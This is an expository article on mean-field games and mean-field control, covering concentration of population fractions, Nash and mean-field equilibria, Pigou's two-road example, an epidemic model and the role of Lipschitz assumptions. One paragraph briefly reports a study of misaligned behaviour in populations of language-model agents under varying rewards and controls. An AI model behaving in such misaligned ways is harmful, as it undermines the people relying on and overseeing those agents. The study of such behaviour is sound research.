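# Mean-field games and mean-field control for large populations of learning agents: the standard model, its assumptions and the role of Lipschitz continuity

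## What a mean-field model replaces and the concepts it uses

A mean-field model describes a large population of similar decision-makers mathematically. It replaces the individuals with one representative agent and a distribution, such as the fraction of drivers on each road, of households at each level of savings, or of people who are infected. Agents affect one another only through this distribution, which is called the mean field. The model is a mean-field game if every agent pursues its own reward, and a mean-field control problem if a planner chooses one policy to maximise the average reward of all agents.

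The method comes from the physics of many identical particles. Researchers now apply it to traffic, epidemics, energy markets, robot swarms and, most recently, populations of language models. *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026) describes a network of language-model agents that answer a shared question from private evidence. It uses an equation for only three quantities: the fractions of agents that are correct, uncertain and hallucinating. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), the agents play a game in which they try to agree on one of two words, and the state of the population is the fraction of agents holding each possible memory of past exchanges.

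### From joint states to fractions

If each of N agents is in one of S states, the population has S^N possible joint states, each of which lists the state of every agent. Twenty robots on a floor of ten cells, where several robots may share a cell, have 10²⁰ joint states. When each agent also has k actions to choose from, a table with one value for every joint state and joint action has S^N × k^N entries, and each further agent multiplies its size by S × k. Carmona and Laurière (2026), in *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*, treat this growth as a basic barrier to multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. They note that neural networks can reduce the storage, but that exploring the joint actions may still take a great deal of data and computation.

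Much of the table is redundant if the agents are alike. Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, give two conditions for this. The game must be symmetric, so that every agent faces the same rules, and anonymous, so that shuffling the other agents makes no difference to a given one. Agents who meet both conditions are exchangeable, so only the number of agents in each state matters. Guo and Laurière (2026), in *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games*, retell an early example from the field, in which a meeting starts once a certain proportion of the participants has arrived. Someone deciding when to set out has to guess the starting time, which depends on how many colleagues have arrived but not on which ones.

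There are far fewer possible counts than joint states. A hundred people who are each susceptible or infected have 2¹⁰⁰ joint states, about 10³⁰, but only 101 possible counts of the infected. The twenty robots have 10²⁰ joint states but only about ten million possible sets of counts.

Counting the agents in each state still leaves too many possibilities. The number of ways to spread N agents over S states grows roughly like N^(S−1), and a thousand robots on the same ten cells have about 3 × 10²¹ possible counts. A mean-field model simplifies further by using the fact that almost all of these counts are too improbable to matter.

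### Why the fractions settle

Toss N fair coins and write 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Each toss has variance 1/4. Variances of independent tosses add up, so the number of heads has variance N/4, and the fraction of heads, which is that number divided by N, has variance 1/(4N). The standard deviation of the fraction is the square root of this:

0.5/√N

The spread is 0.05 for 100 coins and 0.005 for 10,000 coins. In about 95 of 100 repetitions, 10,000 coins therefore show between 49 and 51 per cent heads. Multiplying the number of coins by a hundred reduces the spread only tenfold, but adding enough coins makes it as small as we like.

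If each of N agents is independently infected with probability p, the infected fraction has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/N), which is largest at p = 1/2. With S states, the absolute differences between the actual fractions and the underlying probabilities add up, on average, to at most √((S−1)/N), or 0.03 for ten states and 10,000 agents. More generally, Carmona and Laurière state that the population average of any fixed bounded quantity has an error of order 1/√N, provided that the agents are independent given any shocks they share. They also warn that in models with continuous states, the error in the whole distribution can depend on the dimension of the state space as well as on N.

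Shared shocks limit how predictable the fraction of heads can become. If every pair of coins has correlation ρ, the variance of the fraction is (ρ + (1−ρ)/N)/4, which approaches ρ/4 as N grows. A correlation of 0.01 leaves a standard deviation of at least 0.05, so the fraction for a million such coins is no more predictable than for 100 independent ones. Weather that affects every driver or news that reaches every trader has this effect. A mean-field model can still include such shocks, but the mean field is then random. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) replaces the agents in simulated language-model societies with fitted substitutes that take little compute. It takes a related caution from the mean-field literature, that a shared driver can produce a power law, a pattern often read as a sign of collective change, when no such change is under way.

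Interacting agents are not independent, even without shared shocks, because each agent's next state depends on the others. The mean-field argument still works because of propagation of chaos, the result that agents become independent of one another, given the mean field, as the population grows. How quickly this happens depends on the strength of the interaction, so it cannot be inferred from the behavior of independent coin tosses.

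Besides being smaller, the limit model simplifies each agent's policy. In a finite game, an agent's best policy generally depends on the other agents' states. With infinitely many agents, a known starting distribution and no shared shocks, the population follows a predictable path, so an agent needs to know only the time and its own state. Laurière, Perrin and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Mean Field Games*, count this among the main advantages of the approach. The agent can also ignore its own effect on the population, because one agent among N who changes state shifts the fractions of agents in two states by 1/N each, which vanishes as N grows.

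### Decisions and equilibria

A small epidemic model in Guo and Laurière's book illustrates most of the vocabulary. A person is susceptible or infected, and at each step either socialises or keeps a perfect distance. A susceptible person who socialises catches the disease with a probability equal to a constant, say 0.8, times the infected fraction of the population. Infected people recover with a fixed probability. The model penalises both distancing and being infected.

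If the infected fraction is fixed at 0.3, one person's problem becomes a **Markov decision process**, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and next-state probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. Here, socialising while susceptible leads to infection with probability 0.24. A **policy**, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, a susceptible person might keep a distance with probability 0.7.

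When the process has no fixed end, a **discount factor** γ between 0 and 1 keeps the total reward finite by weighting a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts about a third as much as an immediate one, and a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 1/(1−γ) = 10. Models with a finite horizon H don't need discounting.

A **Nash equilibrium** is a set of policies, one for each agent, such that no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. The prisoner's dilemma is the usual example. Two suspects who both stay silent serve one year each, and two who both confess serve three. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves five years. Each suspect does better by confessing whatever the other does, so mutual confession is the only equilibrium, even though the two then serve six years in total instead of two. A planner who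 wanted to minimize the total would have both stay silent. Mean-field control solves the planner's problem for a large population, while mean-field games look for an equilibrium.

**Exploitability** measures how far a set of policies is from equilibrium, as the most that any one agent can gain by switching policy while the others keep theirs. It is one year for mutual silence and zero for mutual confession. When no agent can gain more than ε, the policies form an ε-Nash equilibrium. *On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Mean Field Games* (Djete and Touzi, 2026) traces the explicit definition of ε-Nash equilibrium to the economist Roy Radner, who wanted to model approximate rationality in large economic systems, where exact best responses may be unrealistic.

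In the infinite population, a mean-field equilibrium is a policy that is optimal against the distribution that results when everyone follows it. Suppose the best policy against an infected fraction of 0.3 is to keep a distance, but the fraction falls to 0.1 once everyone does so. Keeping a distance is then an equilibrium only if it is also optimal against 0.1.

### Distances and smoothness

Measuring the error in a distribution requires a distance between distributions. The **ℓ1 distance** is the sum over states of the absolute differences. For example, the distance between a population that is 50 per cent infected and one that is 60 per cent infected is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The ℓ1 distance does not depend on how far apart the states are. If everybody on a street moves from house 0 to house 1, the ℓ1 distance between the old and new distributions is 2, the same as if everybody moves to house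 10. The **Wasserstein distance**, which is the smallest average distance the mass has to travel, is 1 for the first move and 10 for the second. The Wasserstein distance is usually the better choice when states are positions or amounts of money, while ℓ1 suits a short list of unordered states.

A function f is Lipschitz if there is a constant L such that, for all inputs x and y,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L |x − y|.

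The smallest such L is the **Lipschitz constant** of f, the largest factor by which f can scale a difference between inputs. In the epidemic, the infection probability is 0.8 times the infected fraction, so its constant is 0.8. The constant depends on how distance is measured. A change of 0.1 in the infected fraction is a change of 0.2 in ℓ1 distance, so the same function has the constant 0.4 with respect to ℓ1. Constants from different papers are therefore directly comparable only if the papers use the same distance.

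Many functions have no finite Lipschitz constant. The square root is continuous but infinitely steep at 0, and a function that jumps at a threshold is not continuous. The table shows how much each output changes when the input rises slightly, starting from 0 for the square root and from just below the threshold for a function that jumps from 0 to 1.

| Change in input | Output change, 0.8x | Output change, √x | Output change, jump |
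|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00008 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000008 | 0.001 | 1 |

For the square root, the magnification rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000 down the column, so no single constant bounds it. The output error still goes to zero with the input error, but more slowly. Continuity alone is enough for Guo and Laurière to prove that a mean-field equilibrium exists in a finite model, but it does not bound the error at a given N. With a Lipschitz constant L, a random error of 0.005 in the population fractions produces an output error of at most 0.005 × L.

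The approximation can fail at a jump, even for a large population. Suppose a road closes when more than half of the drivers choose it, and an odd number of drivers each choose it independently with probability 1/2. In the infinite model, exactly half of the drivers choose the road, so it stays open. In the finite population, it closes half of the time, regardless of the number of drivers.

Whether smoothness holds is thus partly an empirical question, and the early evidence for language models is discouraging. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test of whether misaligned behaviour in populations of language-model agents varies smoothly with the strength of rewards and controls, as many mean-field models assume. No population showed a smooth regime. In two earlier experiments with smaller models, the population either saturated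 or failed to respond. These experiments varied incentives, not the population distribution, so they do not directly measure how sharply agents react to one another, but they are still a reason to check smoothness before relying on it.

A Lipschitz constant matters most for a function that acts repeatedly on its own output. The population update map, which takes today's distribution and a policy to tomorrow's distribution, is such a function. If its constant in the distribution is L, then t steps multiply an initial error by at most L^t. After fifty steps, this factor is about 117 for L = 1.1 and about 0.005 for L = 0.9.

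A **non-expansive map** has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and a **contraction** has a constant strictly below 1. Let x be the fraction of commuters on the first of two roads. If everyone switches roads every day, x becomes 1 − x. This map is non-expansive because differences neither grow nor shrink, but a population that starts at 0.2 alternates between 0.2 and 0.8 forever. If instead 70 per cent of those on the first road stay there each day and 20 per cent of those on the second move over, x becomes 0.5x + 0.2, which is a contraction with constant 0.5. Starting from x = 1, the fraction goes to 0.7, 0.55 and 0.475, and approaches 0.4. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, every contraction on a complete space has exactly one fixed point, and applying the map repeatedly leads to it from any start.

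### How the theory developed

Economists were the first to study games with infinitely many players. Schmeidler (1973), in *Equilibrium points of nonatomic games*, extended Nash's existence theorem to a continuum of players and showed that, under a restriction on the payoffs, there is an equilibrium in which nobody needs to randomise. In 1988, Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Rosenthal applied the idea to games played over time. Such models represent every player in the continuum, which creates technical problems once each player has their own random shocks. Laurière and colleagues explain that mean-field games avoid these problems by describing only a representative player and a distribution.

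Two groups took that step in the mid-2000s. The mathematicians Lasry and Lions started from Nash equilibria among N players and derived the limiting equations as N goes to infinity. The engineers Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines worked in the other direction, applying the solution of the limiting problem to the finite game and showing that one player's gain from deviating is of order 1/√N. Both groups worked in continuous time, using differential equations. In 2010, Diogo Gomes and colleagues began studying models with discrete time and finitely many states, which are closer to what a computer can learn from samples.

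Researchers turned to reinforcement learning in the late 2010s. In 2019 Xin Guo and colleagues combined Q-learning, a standard method for estimating the value of each action from experience, with repeated updates of the population distribution, and proved convergence under a contraction condition. Much of the work since has tried to weaken such conditions or solve larger problems. Guo and Laurière's 2026 book treats equilibrium computation as both an optimisation problem and a fixed-point problem, and points to recent methods for policies that take the population distribution as an input. Such policies are useful when shared shocks make the population unpredictable.

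All of this work relies on the infinite population approximating a finite one, and the approximation is weaker than the limit theorems may suggest. The economist Guilherme Carmona (2003) showed that a strategy is an equilibrium of a continuum game exactly when it gives approximate equilibria, with vanishing error, in some sequence of growing finite games. Carmona also observed that some continuum equilibria are artefacts, in that no exact equilibria of finite games approach them. Djete and Touzi point out that most guarantees bound the gain from deviating only on average, so the gain can still be large in rare cases. A theorem about N going to infinity also doesn't give the error for any particular N. Traffic systems and financial markets have many participants, but as Yardim and colleagues remark, the approximation is of limited use if it needs an astronomical number of them. Someone with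 a population of 500 or 50,000 agents needs to know how much one agent could gain by abandoning the mean-field policy, and what in the model determines that amount.

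## Choosing and writing down the model

That amount depends on whose reward counts, whether the population changes over time, how agents affect one another and what each of them can observe. The modeller makes these choices before any calculation.

### Whose reward counts

The smallest example in which the first choice matters comes from the economist Arthur Pigou. Many drivers each choose once between two roads. The first always takes an hour, and the second takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers who use it. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) solves the example both as a game and as a control problem.

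If the drivers choose for themselves, the problem is a game. Whenever x is below 1, the second road is faster, so anyone on the first road gains by switching. Only x = 1 leaves nobody with a reason to switch, and everyone then drives for an hour. A planner would instead minimise the average time,

x · x + (1 − x) · 1.

The derivative is 2x − 1, so the best split is even. Half the drivers take an hour and half take thirty minutes, which averages 3/4 of an hour. The ratio of the two averages, 4/3, is the price of anarchy, a standard measure of how much worse a population does when its members act in their own interest.

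The answers differ because drivers slow each other down. Moving a small share δ of the drivers onto the second road adds about 2xδ to the total time spent there. Half of this is their own driving time, and the other half is delay to the drivers already on the road. The planner counts both halves, but a driver counts only their own driving time. Under the planner's even split, a driver on the first road could save 30 minutes by switching, so the split is not an equilibrium. If all drivers choose by tossing a coin, they take 45 minutes on average. One who always chose the second road would take 30, so the exploitability of the coin-tossing policy is 15 minutes. With a toll worth x hours on the second road, drivers would count both halves, and the even split would become the equilibrium.

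The right model depends on who chooses the policy. Commuters choose their own routes, so a game fits them, while control fits a warehouse whose operator programs every robot. Shao, Shen and Laurière (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Finite Space Mean-Field Type Games*, study an intermediate case, coalitions whose many members share an objective but compete with other coalitions. Suppose two companies each own half of the vehicles on Pigou's roads. If one company sends a share a of all vehicles down the second road and its rival sends b, the first company's vehicles spend a(a + b) + (1/2 − a) hours in total. This is lowest when 2a + b = 1, so both companies choose 1/3, and the average time is 7/9 of an hour. With ten equal companies, the average is about 0.92 hours. Each company is large enough to change the mean field, so it should not be modelled as a representative agent who takes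 the mean field as given. Shao and colleagues point out that methods for pure games or pure control cannot find equilibria between coalitions.

### The finite-horizon game

Yardim and colleagues write a finite-horizon mean-field game as a tuple (S, A, H, P, R, μ₀), where

- S and A are the finite sets of states and actions;
- H is the number of steps;
- P(s′ | s, a, μ) is the probability that an agent in state s who takes action a moves to state s′ when the population distribution is μ;
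- R(s, a, μ) is the agent's reward for that step;
- μ₀ is the initial distribution.

A policy π consists of one rule πₜ for each step. If everyone follows it, the population update map Γ gives the next distribution:

μₜ₊₁(s′) = Γ(μₜ, πₜ)(s′) = Σₛ Σₐ μₜ(s) πₜ(a | s) P(s′ | s, a, μₜ).

The map Γ moves the mass in each state according to the agents' actions and adds up what arrives in s′. The distribution μ appears twice, as the mass that moves and as an argument of P. If P did not depend on μ, Γ would be linear in μ, as in an ordinary Markov chain. Applying Γ repeatedly from μ₀ produces a sequence of distributions μ^π, called the flow of π.

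Now take one agent who uses a policy π′ while the population follows some fixed flow μ. Let J(μ, π′) be the expected sum of this agent's rewards over the H steps. An equilibrium is a policy π̂ and a flow μ̂ that satisfy two conditions:

- **Optimality:** J(μ̂, π̂) ≥ J(μ̂, π′) for every policy π′.
- **Consistency:** μ̂ is the flow that results when everyone follows π̂, that is, μ̂ = μ^π̂.

Each condition is easy to meet on its own. Given a flow, the agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process, which the modeller can solve by finding the best action at each step, working backwards from the last. Given a policy, the modeller computes the flow by applying Γ forwards from μ₀. Meeting both conditions together is harder because each calculation needs the result of the other. An equilibrium exists if P and R are continuous in μ, though there may be several. The exploitability of π is the maximum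 of J(μ^π, π′) over π′, minus J(μ^π, π).

The modeller should also write down the N-agent game, since that is the game of real interest. It has the same P and R, with the empirical distribution in place of μₜ. Guo and Laurière specify that initial states are independent, that agents draw their actions independently given the current states, and that their next states are independent given those states and actions. These conditions are easy to overlook. Two taxis pursuing the same passenger violate the last one, since only one can get the fare.

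The state has to include everything about an agent that affects its future. In Guo and Laurière's traffic model, a driver's state is the current road link and the number of steps left before the driver can move again. They note that adding the destination to the state would let drivers with different destinations share one model. More generally, including an agent's type in the state lets the same rules apply to agents of every type. However, this enlarges the state space and leaves fewer agents of each type to average over.

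### The epidemic model

The epidemic model in Guo and Laurière's book has three parameters: the infection strength w and the recovery probability p, which both lie between 0 and 1, and the cost of distancing, here called c. The infected fraction of the population is μ(I).

| State | Action | Probability of being infected at the next step | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptible | Socialise | w · μ(I) | 0 |
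| Susceptible | Keep distance | 0 | −c |
| Infected | Socialise | 1 − p | −1 |
| Infected | Keep distance | 1 − p | −1 − c |

Distancing protects only the person who does it. Infected people would pay c for nothing, so in the game they always socialise. If susceptible people socialise with probability q, the infected fraction x = μ(I) changes in one step to

x′ = (1 − p)x + (1 − x)qwx.

The first term counts people who have not recovered, and the second counts new infections.

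A susceptible person should keep their distance when the infection risk wx, multiplied by the future loss from being infected, exceeds c. At the last step that loss is zero, because the game ends before a new infection can cause any loss, so everyone socialises. One step earlier the loss is 1, so with w = 0.8 and c = 0.3, people keep their distance if x is above 0.375. At earlier steps an infection can last for several steps, so people keep their distance at a lower x. The burst of socialising at the end is realistic if the population disperses after H steps, as at the end of a school term, but it is an artefact if the modeller chose H for convenience.

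### The stationary game

A stationary game has no last step. It replaces H and μ₀ with a discount factor γ, which gives the tuple (S, A, P, R, γ), and it replaces the flow with a single distribution. In Yardim and colleagues' definition, a policy π* and a distribution μ* are an equilibrium under two conditions:

- **Stability:** μ* = Γ(μ*, π*).
- **Optimality:** π* maximises the expected value of Σₜ γ^t R(sₜ, aₜ, μ*) for an agent whose first state is drawn from μ*.

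We can find a stationary equilibrium by hand for the epidemic with w = 0.8, p = 0.2, c = 0.3 and γ = 0.9. A susceptible person who always keeps a distance incurs a cost of 0.3 per step, or a discounted total of 3. The total is 5.5 for someone who is infected now and keeps a distance after recovering. Infection therefore adds a cost of 2.5, or 2.25 after one step of discounting. If a fraction x of the population is infected, socialising adds an expected cost of 0.8x × 2.25 = 1.8x, which equals the cost of distancing when x = 1/6. Susceptible people are then indifferent between the two actions, so any mixture of them is optimal.

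The infected share must also stay constant, which determines q, the probability that a susceptible person socialises. Each step, 0.2 × 1/6 = 1/30 of the population recovers, and 5/6 × q × 0.8 × 1/6 = q/9 becomes infected. These are equal when q = 0.3, so in equilibrium a sixth of the population is infected and susceptible people socialise 30 per cent of the time.

A second stationary equilibrium, in which nobody is infected and everyone socialises, also meets both conditions. However, a small outbreak would grow by about 60 per cent per step, because each infected person infects 0.8 others and recovers with probability 0.2. The stability condition guarantees only that a population exactly at μ* stays there, not that it returns after a disturbance or reaches μ* from its actual starting point.

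Even if the population approaches μ*, it may take too long. Suppose half of the population is infected at first and everyone follows the equilibrium policy with q = 0.3. After ten steps the infected fraction is still 0.29, far from its equilibrium value of 1/6. With γ = 0.9, those ten steps carry about 65 per cent of the total discount weight, and during them a susceptible person would do better to keep a distance every day.

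A stationary model thus suits a population that settled long ago, or one that settles in much less than 1/(1 − γ) steps. Modelling an outbreak or a rush hour requires a flow, which is a sequence of distributions over time. The modeller can keep the discount factor, but the sequence is then infinite. Laurière and colleagues observe that a time-dependent policy can adjust behaviour at each step as the distribution changes, unlike a stationary policy.

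### Mean-field control

In the game, an agent chooses π′ to maximise J(μ^π̂, π′), with the flow held fixed at what the others produce. A planner chooses π to maximise J(μ^π, π), so the flow changes with the policy. The planner compares only policies that the whole population adopts. A single agent who deviates has no mass, so the deviation changes neither the distribution nor the average reward. The agent might gain by deviating, but the model assumes that agents follow the planner's policy.

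The planner's problem is itself a Markov decision process, and its state is the distribution. *Model-Free Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning* (2019) contains an early version of this formulation. With finitely many individual states and no shared shocks, it has four parts:

- The state is μ.
- The action is a whole rule h, which gives the probability of each individual action in each individual state.
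- The reward is the population average, r(μ, h) = Σₛ Σₐ μ(s) h(a | s) R(s, a, μ).
- The next state is Γ(μ, h), with certainty.

If V(μ) is the best discounted total from μ onwards, it satisfies the Bellman equation

V(μ) = max over h of { r(μ, h) + γ V(Γ(μ, h)) }.

The planner's action has to be a rule covering every state, because the next distribution depends on what the agents in every state do. So the planner cannot find the best action for one state at a time, as one can for a single agent. *Mean-Field Controls with Q-learning for Cooperative MARL* (2020) describes redefining the action in this way as the key to dynamic programming for the problem.

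Shared shocks make the next distribution random, so the equation then uses the expected value of V. Motte and Pham (2019), in *Mean-field Markov decision processes with common noise and open-loop controls*, derive this case as the limit of N cooperating agents and give a rate of convergence. Their planner observes the shared shocks but not necessarily the individual states. In Carmona and Laurière's computer security example, each computer is defended or undefended, and infected or susceptible, while a shared shock changes the intensity of attacks. The planner sets four probabilities of switching protection on or off, one for each state. The distribution has three free numbers and the action has four, regardless of the number of computers.

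The problem no longer grows with N, but it is still large. Its state is continuous, and with ten individual states and four actions there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, deterministic rules to choose from at each distribution.

In the epidemic model, a planner can lower the average cost below its equilibrium level. Suppose the epidemic starts at the stationary equilibrium, with a sixth of the population infected. If everyone keeps to the equilibrium policy, the average person's total discounted cost from distancing and infection is 3.42. A planner could instead make all susceptible people keep a distance for five steps, which lowers the infected fraction to about 0.055, and then hold it there by letting them socialise about 26 per cent of the time. This reduces the total to 3.12, and the best plan may reduce it further. But self-interested people would not keep to this plan, because at an infected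 fraction of 0.055 the expected loss from socialising is at most 0.14, less than half the cost of keeping a distance.

### States or state-action pairs

Pigou's drivers have only one state, so a distribution over states contains no information about traffic. They affect one another through their actions, and the mean field has to be a distribution over state-action pairs,

ν(s, a) = μ(s) π(a | s),

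which is the fraction of agents who are in state s and take action a. P and R then depend on ν instead of μ. Guo and Laurière's traffic model needs ν as well, because the travel time on a link depends on how many drivers choose to enter it at that step. Their model of a crowd on a grid does not, since the penalty for crowding depends only on how many people occupy a cell.

The epidemic model above is a less obvious case. Its risk is w · μ(I), so an infected person who stays at home is as dangerous as one who goes out. Counting only infected people who socialise, with a risk of w · ν(I, socialise), would be more realistic, but it would not change the game. Infected people gain nothing from distancing, so they all socialise and the two risks are equal.

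It makes a large difference for a planner, who can now stop all new infections by isolating the infected and letting everyone else socialise. With a sixth of the population infected at the start, the discounted total is 0.77 per person, compared with 3.12 for the plan above. Writing the risk in terms of μ(I) would have excluded quarantine, the obvious policy.

With ten states and four actions, the more general mean field ν has 40 entries, whereas μ has 10. For 10,000 independent agents, this doubles the bound on the average ℓ1 gap between actual fractions and underlying probabilities from 0.03 to about 0.06. A change in policy also shifts ν immediately but shifts μ only from the next step, so if R depends on ν, an abrupt change in behaviour abruptly changes rewards within the same step. For these reasons, it is sensible to use μ unless actions affect other agents directly.

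### What policies can see

A policy may depend on the agent's own state alone, or on the distribution as well. The planner's Bellman equation produces policies that depend on both, since it gives a best rule h for each distribution μ. To follow such a policy, each of N agents needs to know the empirical distribution at every step, which may require sensors, communication or a central server.

*On the Near-Optimality of Local Policies in Large Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes a way around this (2022).

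An agent that knows the initial distribution μ₀ can compute how the infinite population's distribution evolves and use that in place of the empirical distribution. In effect, its policy then depends only on its own state and the time.

The two kinds of policy agree as long as the population follows the predicted path. In the epidemic, "keep a distance for five steps" and "keep a distance until the infected fraction falls to 0.055" are the same plan when a sixth of the population is infected at first. If the infected fraction starts at 0.3 instead, the first plan stops with nearly 10 per cent still infected, while the second continues for eight steps. Policies that depend on the distribution are therefore worth the extra effort when the starting point is uncertain, when shared shocks are large, or when N is small enough for random fluctuations to matter.

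In a stationary problem the distribution never changes, so agents do not need to observe it. In *Networked Communication for Decentralised Cooperative Agents in Mean-Field Control* (2025), agents observe only their own state in stationary problems, but observe both their own state and an estimate of the distribution in non-stationary ones.

When agents observe the population distribution, a random fluctuation in it changes what they do, which changes the distribution again. Shao and colleagues therefore limit how steeply policies may respond to the distribution, as well as limiting P and R. In a game, what agents observe also determines which deviations an equilibrium must rule out. Guo and Laurière's guarantee for N agents covers only deviations to policies that depend on time and the agent's own state, not those that also respond to the distribution.

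### The mean-action method

Much of the applied literature uses "mean field" for something else. Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train a finite number of agents, each with its own Q-function, which estimates the total reward that follows from an action. With many agents the Q-function has too many inputs, because it depends on everybody's action. The method simplifies it in two steps. It first assumes that agent i's Q-function is an average of pairwise terms, one for each neighbour k, and then replaces each neighbour's action with the neighbours' mean action āⁱ:

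Qⁱ(s, a¹, …, aᴺ) = average over k of Qⁱ(s, aⁱ, aᵏ) ≈ Qⁱ(s, aⁱ, āⁱ).

The survey *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains the second step by writing each neighbour's action as the mean plus a deviation. The deviations add up to zero, so their first-order effects cancel, and the remaining error depends on how curved Qⁱ is. That error can be large if, for example, each neighbour steers by −1 or +1 and the harm to agent i is the square of a neighbour's steering. When half the neighbours steer each way, the average harm is 1, but the harm at the mean action is 0. Representing each discrete action as a separate category avoids this particular problem, because the mean action is then the fraction of neighbours taking each action.

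The mean action depends on the neighbours' policies, which depend on their own mean actions. The method avoids this circularity by having agents respond to the mean action from the previous step. Later versions allow agents who cannot observe the mean action exactly. *Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still starts from the same pairwise average.

This approach shares little with the models above except the averaging. Each agent has its own neighbours and its own Q-function, and the full state s remains an input, so there is no representative agent and no population update map. Shao and colleagues add that it does not allow a general dependence on the whole population distribution. Garrido-Merchán classifies it as a modelling choice, not a limit theorem. The error bounds for mean-field games and control do not apply to it, so experiments have to establish whether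 it works well for, say, twenty agents on a grid.

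## Stating the Lipschitz assumptions and what each one does

Error bounds for mean-field models depend on how sharply rewards, transitions and policies react to a change in the population. The standard assumptions limit each reaction with a constant. For every state s, every action a and any two distributions μ and μ′,

- rewards: |R(s, a, μ) − R(s, a, μ′)| ≤ L_R ‖μ − μ′‖
- transitions: ‖P(· | s, a, μ) − P(· | s, a, μ′)‖ ≤ L_P ‖μ − μ′‖
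- policies: ‖π(· | s, μ) − π(· | s, μ′)‖ ≤ L_π ‖μ − μ′‖

Here ‖·‖ is the ℓ1 distance, and P(· | s, a, μ) is the whole distribution over next states. In the epidemic model with w = 0.8, rewards don't depend on the population, so L_R = 0. A socialising person's infection probability changes 0.8 times as much as the infected fraction, and both changes double when measured in ℓ1 distance, so L_P = 0.8. The condition on policies matters only if agents observe the population distribution μ, since otherwise L_π = 0.

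Yardim and colleagues state the first two conditions in this form. *On the Statistical Efficiency of Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Yardim and He, 2023) uses total variation distance, which is half the ℓ1 distance. Switching from ℓ1 to total variation leaves L_P unchanged, because it halves both sides, but doubles L_R. Some authors use "total variation norm" for the full ℓ1 sum, so the correct conversion depends on the definition used.

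### Where the proofs use each constant

If the fractions in a finite population differ slightly from those in the limit model, the difference affects the next distribution and each agent's own path and rewards.

The next distribution comes from the population update map Γ. Moving two distributions by the same rule never increases the ℓ1 distance between them, so the existing gap contributes at most itself. The transition probabilities also differ, by up to L_P times the gap, and agents who observe the distribution choose actions with probabilities that differ by up to L_π times the gap. Adding these up gives a Lipschitz constant for Γ:

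L ≤ 1 + L_P + L_π.

Γ therefore has a finite Lipschitz constant whenever P and π do. Without one, errors can compound very quickly. For example, if Γ can turn a small gap of x into a gap of √x, a gap of 0.01 can grow to 0.1 after one step, 0.32 after two and 0.56 after three.

The error in an agent's own path grows more slowly. At each step, its next-state probabilities are off by at most L_P times the current gap, and these errors add up over time rather than multiply. The same argument applies to an agent who deviates from the common policy, so the resulting bounds hold for that agent too.

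L_R bounds the error in the reward that the gap causes. Reward errors do not feed back into the population, so they do not compound, and a missing L_R does less damage than a missing L_P. With a square-root reward, for example, a gap of 0.01 changes the reward by at most 0.1 at that step, and the error shrinks like N^(−1/4) instead of N^(−1/2).

L_R and L_P describe the environment, whereas L_π restricts the policies the modeller considers. The rule "keep a distance whenever more than 10 per cent are infected" has no finite L_π, and when about 10 per cent of the population is infected, a single new case can change everyone's behaviour. A planner who allows only policies with a small L_π avoids this, but may exclude the best policy.

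### Existence needs only continuity

An equilibrium can exist without any of these constants. Guo and Laurière's existence theorem for finite models assumes only that P and R are continuous in the distribution. Its proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which applies to maps that send each point to a set of points. One version of the argument uses the set of all state-action flows that an optimal agent could produce against a given population flow ν. This set is nonempty because an optimal policy exists, and it is convex because the average of two optimal flows is also optimal.

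Kakutani's theorem also requires that if a sequence of population flows approaches ν, and best responses to those flows approach a limit, then that limit is a best response to ν. Only this step and its counterpart for transitions use continuity. If one policy does at least as well as another against every flow in the sequence, continuity ensures that it also does so against ν. The theorem then guarantees a flow that is a best response to itself, which is an equilibrium. A jump in R or P can reverse the comparison in the limit, and some games with jumps have no equilibrium.

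Continuity is also enough for an equilibrium to exist in much larger models. *Discrete-time Risk-sensitive Mean-field Games* (Saldi, Başar and Raginsky, 2018) uses Kakutani's theorem to prove this for a model with continuous states, an infinite horizon and risk-averse agents. The proof assumes bounded, continuous costs, continuous transitions and a compact action set. It also uses a condition that keeps the population from escaping to infinity, which is unnecessary when there are finitely many states.

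Yardim and colleagues nevertheless describe Lipschitz continuity as a minimal assumption under which solutions always exist. Read literally, this is too strong, because continuity is enough. The reward −√μ(s) is not Lipschitz at μ(s) = 0, but it is continuous, so Guo and Laurière's theorem applies. The remark is right that some regularity is needed, since solutions may not exist when the functions are discontinuous.

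The slip does not affect their results. Their lower bounds and hardness proofs concern Lipschitz games, so they also hold for any larger class. Their upper bounds do use the Lipschitz constant. Huang and colleagues also call the assumption minimal and derive the existence of an equilibrium from it, using a different proof. A reader who only wants to know whether an equilibrium exists can check continuity and ignore the constants.

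Continuity also makes the mean-field policy nearly optimal in a large enough population, but it gives no bound on how large the population must be. Guo and Laurière show that when transitions do not depend on the population and rewards are continuous, the mean-field policy is an ε-Nash equilibrium for every ε once N is large enough, at least against deviations that do not depend on the distribution.

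Saldi and colleagues allow transitions to depend on the population as well. They use a **modulus of continuity** ω(r), which is the largest change in the output when the input changes by at most r, and assume that ω(r) goes to zero as r does. A function is Lipschitz if ω(r) ≤ Lr for some constant L. Without this condition, a modeller who knows ω can still calculate an error bound, as with the square-root reward above, but a bound proportional to 1/√N generally requires it.

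### From Lipschitz to contraction

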